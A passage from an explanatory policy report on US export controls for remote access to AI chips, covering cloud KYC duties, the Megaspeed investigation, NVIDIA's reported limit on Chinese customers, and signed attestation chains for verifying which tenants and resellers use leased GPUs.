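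The rule also covers cases in which no restricted company uses the machines. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the requirement to an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. Suppose a company in Seoul rents 800 H200s, trains a model on them with its own staff, and delivers the finished model to a restricted company in Shenzhen. The tenant is correctly identified and did direct the work. The rule still treats the computing as done for the Shenzhen company because of the delivery, even though it happened after the GPUs had finished.

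How this applies to a hosted model is less clear. The preamble's phrase about providing models does not distinguish handing over a model's files from answering questions over the internet. If it includes answering questions, a provider would have to ask who uses its customers' chatbots. It would also need a way to count the TPP when a restricted company sends only a small share of the questions.

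BIS had taken a narrower step in May 2025. It warned in a policy statement that supplying chips to cloud providers could require a license if someone used them to train models "for or on behalf of" companies from arms-embargoed countries, as Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) reported. The new rule is not limited, as that warning was, to uses involving weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

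The duty to investigate extends less clearly down the chain of customers than the restriction does. A chip supplier has to ask who owns or controls the data center's customers, which the National Law Review calls diligence "two layers deep". In the Osaka example, the data center is the first layer below the supplier, Kitano is the second, and the Shenzhen company is the third. The provider could truthfully tell its supplier that no restricted person owns or controls Kitano.

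That answer would not protect a supplier that had good reason to suspect a sublease, because export law defines knowledge broadly. Katten lists an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" as one possible trigger for the license requirement, even in an allied country. It advises data centers to prohibit resale and restricted use in their contracts, reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off, and ask what customers are using the computing for. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) likewise tells companies to ask who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

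Asking every customer these questions takes time, and suppliers seem unsure which answers will be good enough. In late November 2026, NVIDIA told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. CNA's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. It affected Aolani, a Singapore cloud provider that planned to lease computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aolani's intended end user was known, but a halt on whole countries also stops sales to providers with no restricted customers. Those providers would benefit much more from a proof of end use that suppliers trusted.

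### What is known about Megaspeed

It can be hard to establish whom a cloud provider is serving. One example is Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose GPUs Jensen Huang said NVIDIA had counted. Tang reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and requested records from NVIDIA in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. US agents and Singapore police have made on-site checks, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

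Whether Megaspeed sent chips to China is disputed. The company said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of this, and NVIDIA said its site visits had found none. Singapore and Malaysia are still investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went on elsewhere. Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia* reported in November 2026 that nobody had yet established a breach of US rules.

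Who controls Megaspeed is also in question. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), the company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares went to a British Virgin Islands company named after the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. By that November, corporate records no longer listed her as a director, and the shares had moved to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Yet Singapore's government, which began its investigation in February 2025, has described her as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time and one of its key controllers. It suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

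A KYC check of Megaspeed in 2024 that looked only at the share register would have found a Singaporean owner. In October 2025, NVIDIA similarly described the company as wholly owned and operated from outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, according to a New York Times report relayed in Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. A certificate for Megaspeed's signing key could have correctly identified the company and its registered owner without showing who controlled it.

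Znews explains that serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal when the chips were bought, but could be if Megaspeed had bought them on a Chinese company's behalf. Tom's Hardware cites research by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linking Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Megaspeed's total assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion in 2024, according to the Associated Press. This growth is a good reason to ask who financed the purchases and who had agreed to use the chips, though it is not evidence of a violation.

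Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the census includes an attestation from each GPU, it could be strong evidence about diversion, since a missing chip would not return one. Finding out whether someone else had commissioned the purchases would require contracts, payment records and correspondence.

### NVIDIA's reported limit on Chinese business

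The Financial Times reported on November 3, 2026, that NVIDIA had set its own condition on who cloud providers serve, telling them to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper had five sources, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). NVIDIA's staff reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and it applied worldwide but only to new contracts. No written version has appeared. NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied the instruction to Agence France-Presse, and said that US policy encouraged clouds to "win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

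The Vanguard USA describes the 51 percent as a share of services, while TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes it as a share of revenue. The difference could decide whether a provider complies. Suppose a provider rents 600 GPUs to Chinese customers at $2.00 an hour and 400 to others at $3.25. The other customers account for 52 percent of its hourly revenue ($1,300 of $2,500) but only 40 percent of the GPUs.

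If NVIDIA measured computing, a 49 percent limit would keep Chinese customers just below the level at which BIS applies its older control. A large provider could still exceed the new threshold. In a data center with 10,000 H200s, for example, 49 percent is 4,900 GPUs, or 77,576,800 TPP.

Resale also makes it harder to calculate a provider's non-Chinese share. If the Osaka provider counted Kitano as a Japanese customer, all 1,000 of Kitano's GPUs would go toward that share, including the 800 in use by the Shenzhen company. Providers have a reason to count this way. One Singapore company called it difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The same article describes a deal in which Tencent, a Chinese technology company, leases 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from Oracle.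 That direct lease is easy to classify because Tencent is the named customer. Subleases are harder to classify, and the reported instruction includes no rule for them.

### Chains of delegation

Kitano could make its sublease visible by signing a statement that approves its customer's key. The provider would already have signed one for Kitano. With the statement from the two-signature protocol, in which a tenant approves the workload key, the chain would look like this:

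*C*<sub>1</sub> = Sign(provider's key; *k*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>)

*C*<sub>2</sub> = Sign(Kitano's key; *k*<sub>2</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *H*(*C*<sub>1</sub>))

*D* = Sign(customer's key; *w*, *H*(*E*), *l*, *x*)

Here *k*<sub>1</sub> is Kitano's public key, *q*<sub>1</sub> the list of its 1,000 GPUs and *x*<sub>1</sub> the date its lease expires. The values *k*<sub>2</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the same facts for the Shenzhen company and its 800 GPUs. As before, *w* is the workload key, *E* the attestation evidence, *l* the lease and *x* the time at which the approval expires. A verifier makes three checks:

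1. Each statement carries a valid signature from the key that the previous statement approved.
2. The customer's GPUs are all on Kitano's list, and the customer's rights expire no later than Kitano's.
3. The evidence contains *w* and comes from GPUs on the customer's list.

If all three succeed and nobody has stolen a key, the provider approved Kitano, Kitano approved its customer, and the customer approved the workload. Another reseller would add one more statement of the same form, and the longer chain would still prove that each company vouched for the next.

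The chain of signed statements does not prove that the last company in it is the end user. If that company runs the job for a client that has no key, the client signs nothing. The chain then contains the same statements as if the company were working for itself, and no check of the signatures can distinguish the two cases. Adding the client to the chain would resolve the question for that company, but the client could also be acting for someone else.

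A chain still provides better evidence than there was in the Kitano example. An auditor could see that one key had 800 GPUs, add up the TPP and ask for a license. If Kitano promised the same GPU to two companies, it would appear on both their lists. The provider could also require every tenant either to pass on its GPUs in a signed statement or to declare that it was using them for its own work. A tenant that stayed silent about a sublease would then be breaking its contract.

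Kitano's signature approves a key, not a legal name, so an independent body would have to certify who owned the key, as it did for Hakone. Kitano might also resist giving the provider a list of its customers, because the provider could offer them a lower price. Kitano could send the chain to an auditor instead. Finding a company that rents from several resellers would require combining the resellers' customer lists, and competitors that exchange customer information may breach competition law. Egan and Heim anticipated this and asked the US government for guidance on what providers could share.

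### Copying a key and using it for someone else

A tenant's signature is useful only if the tenant controls its key. A hardware security module can prevent the key from being copied, but the tenant can still sign at somebody else's request. The module returns the same signature whether the tenant wanted the job for itself or was following a client's instructions.

Login credentials raise the same problem. Vossaert, Lapon and colleagues (2013) noted in *Client-Side Biometric Verification Based on Trusted Computing* that smart cards stop people from copying credentials but do not fully stop them from sharing them. They described two kinds of deterrent. One ties all of a person's credentials together, so that anyone who lends one lends them all. The other ties the credential to a valuable secret, such as credit card information.

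Vossaert and colleagues proposed tying the credential to its owner's fingerprint. A certificate contains a hash of the fingerprint data. When the owner logs in, a small trusted program takes control of the computer, shows which service requested the login, and compares a fresh scan with the stored data. The computer's TPM then attests that this program made the comparison, which shows the service that the credential's owner was present. They built a prototype with an ordinary USB fingerprint reader and an Android phone. The scheme relies on the fingerprint reader being accurate and the trusted program having no flaws.

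A company would be unlikely to lend its compute key to anyone if the key could also authorize payments from its bank account, and a fingerprint check would show which employee had approved a session. Both measures would help the company protect its key from thieves and careless employees. But neither would stop it from running jobs for a client, because it can do that without handing over the key. Its own employee can scan a finger and approve the client's job without putting the bank account at risk.

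Companies often have ordinary business reasons to run jobs for someone else. Consultants train models for clients, and subsidiaries run jobs for their parent companies. A rule that treated every signature on such work as misuse would outlaw a large part of the industry. Regulators therefore need to know which clients are behind the work, and hardware attestation cannot identify them.

### Whether signatures deter false statements

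Defenders of tenant signatures can accept all of this, because they want a signature to show that a named company made a specific statement about particular GPUs on a known date, even if it doesn't reveal the end user. If Kitano declared that it was using all 1,000 GPUs for its own Japanese customers, and investigators later found the Shenzhen company using 800 of them, Kitano could not blame a clerical error in the provider's database.

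This is a good argument, and courts and customs authorities already rely on declarations in a similar way. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed covered possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities suspected inaccurate statements but could not establish that the person they were investigating had committed a crime, which shows how much depends on other evidence.

A company with no scruples would make a false statement if the gain exceeded the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Prices for smuggled hardware indicate how large the gain can be. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 internationally reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026, a difference of $2.2 million before the smuggler's costs. If the chance of discovery were five percent, the penalty would have to exceed $44 million per rack to remove the profit. A signature makes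 a penalty easier to impose because it establishes who made the statement. It raises the chance of discovery much less, since someone still has to find the hidden end user.

The company that signs must also be able to pay the penalty. A signature from an established business with local directors and assets is therefore worth more than one from a firm set up a month earlier. A provider could ask new resellers for a deposit or bank guarantee to cover at least part of the penalty.

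Signed declarations could make providers less careful. The Osaka provider could file Kitano's declaration and stop asking questions, and Kitano could do the same with a declaration from its customer. Under BIS's definition of knowledge, a provider that saw clear signs of a sublease could not rely on a signed denial, but a provider that did not look would see fewer signs.

### Comparing attested tenants with actual end users

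The two sides disagree partly about facts that an audit could establish. Auditors would draw a random sample of leases, record which tenant the attestation evidence identified, then find out by other means who had directed the work and received the results. They would need contracts, payment records, interviews with engineers and access to the finished models. They would then classify each lease by whether the tenant was the end user, had disclosed another end user, or had concealed one.

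A high share of concealed end users would support the skeptics. To test the defenders' claim, providers could require signed declarations of end use for half the leases, chosen at random, and keep their normal contracts for the rest. If declarations deter false statements, the half with declarations should contain fewer concealed end users. The auditors would need about 430 leases in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the concealed share from ten percent to five. They should also report the results by GPU-hours, because one concealed customer with 800 GPUs matters more under the export rule than 50 with one GPU each.

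Closed enforcement cases could provide a cheaper early test of signed declarations. If the authorities publish who used Megaspeed's GPUs, researchers could compare those companies with the names on its accounts and assess whether signed declarations would have exposed any difference sooner. Such cases include only arrangements that someone discovered, so they are not a random sample.

Auditors will also miss some concealed end users and record those tenants as honest. To estimate how many, the organizers could arrange test leases in which a cooperating company secretly worked for another. If the auditors identified the real end user in 12 of 20 test leases, they would probably be missing around 40 percent of concealed end users in the whole sample, and could adjust their estimate to match.
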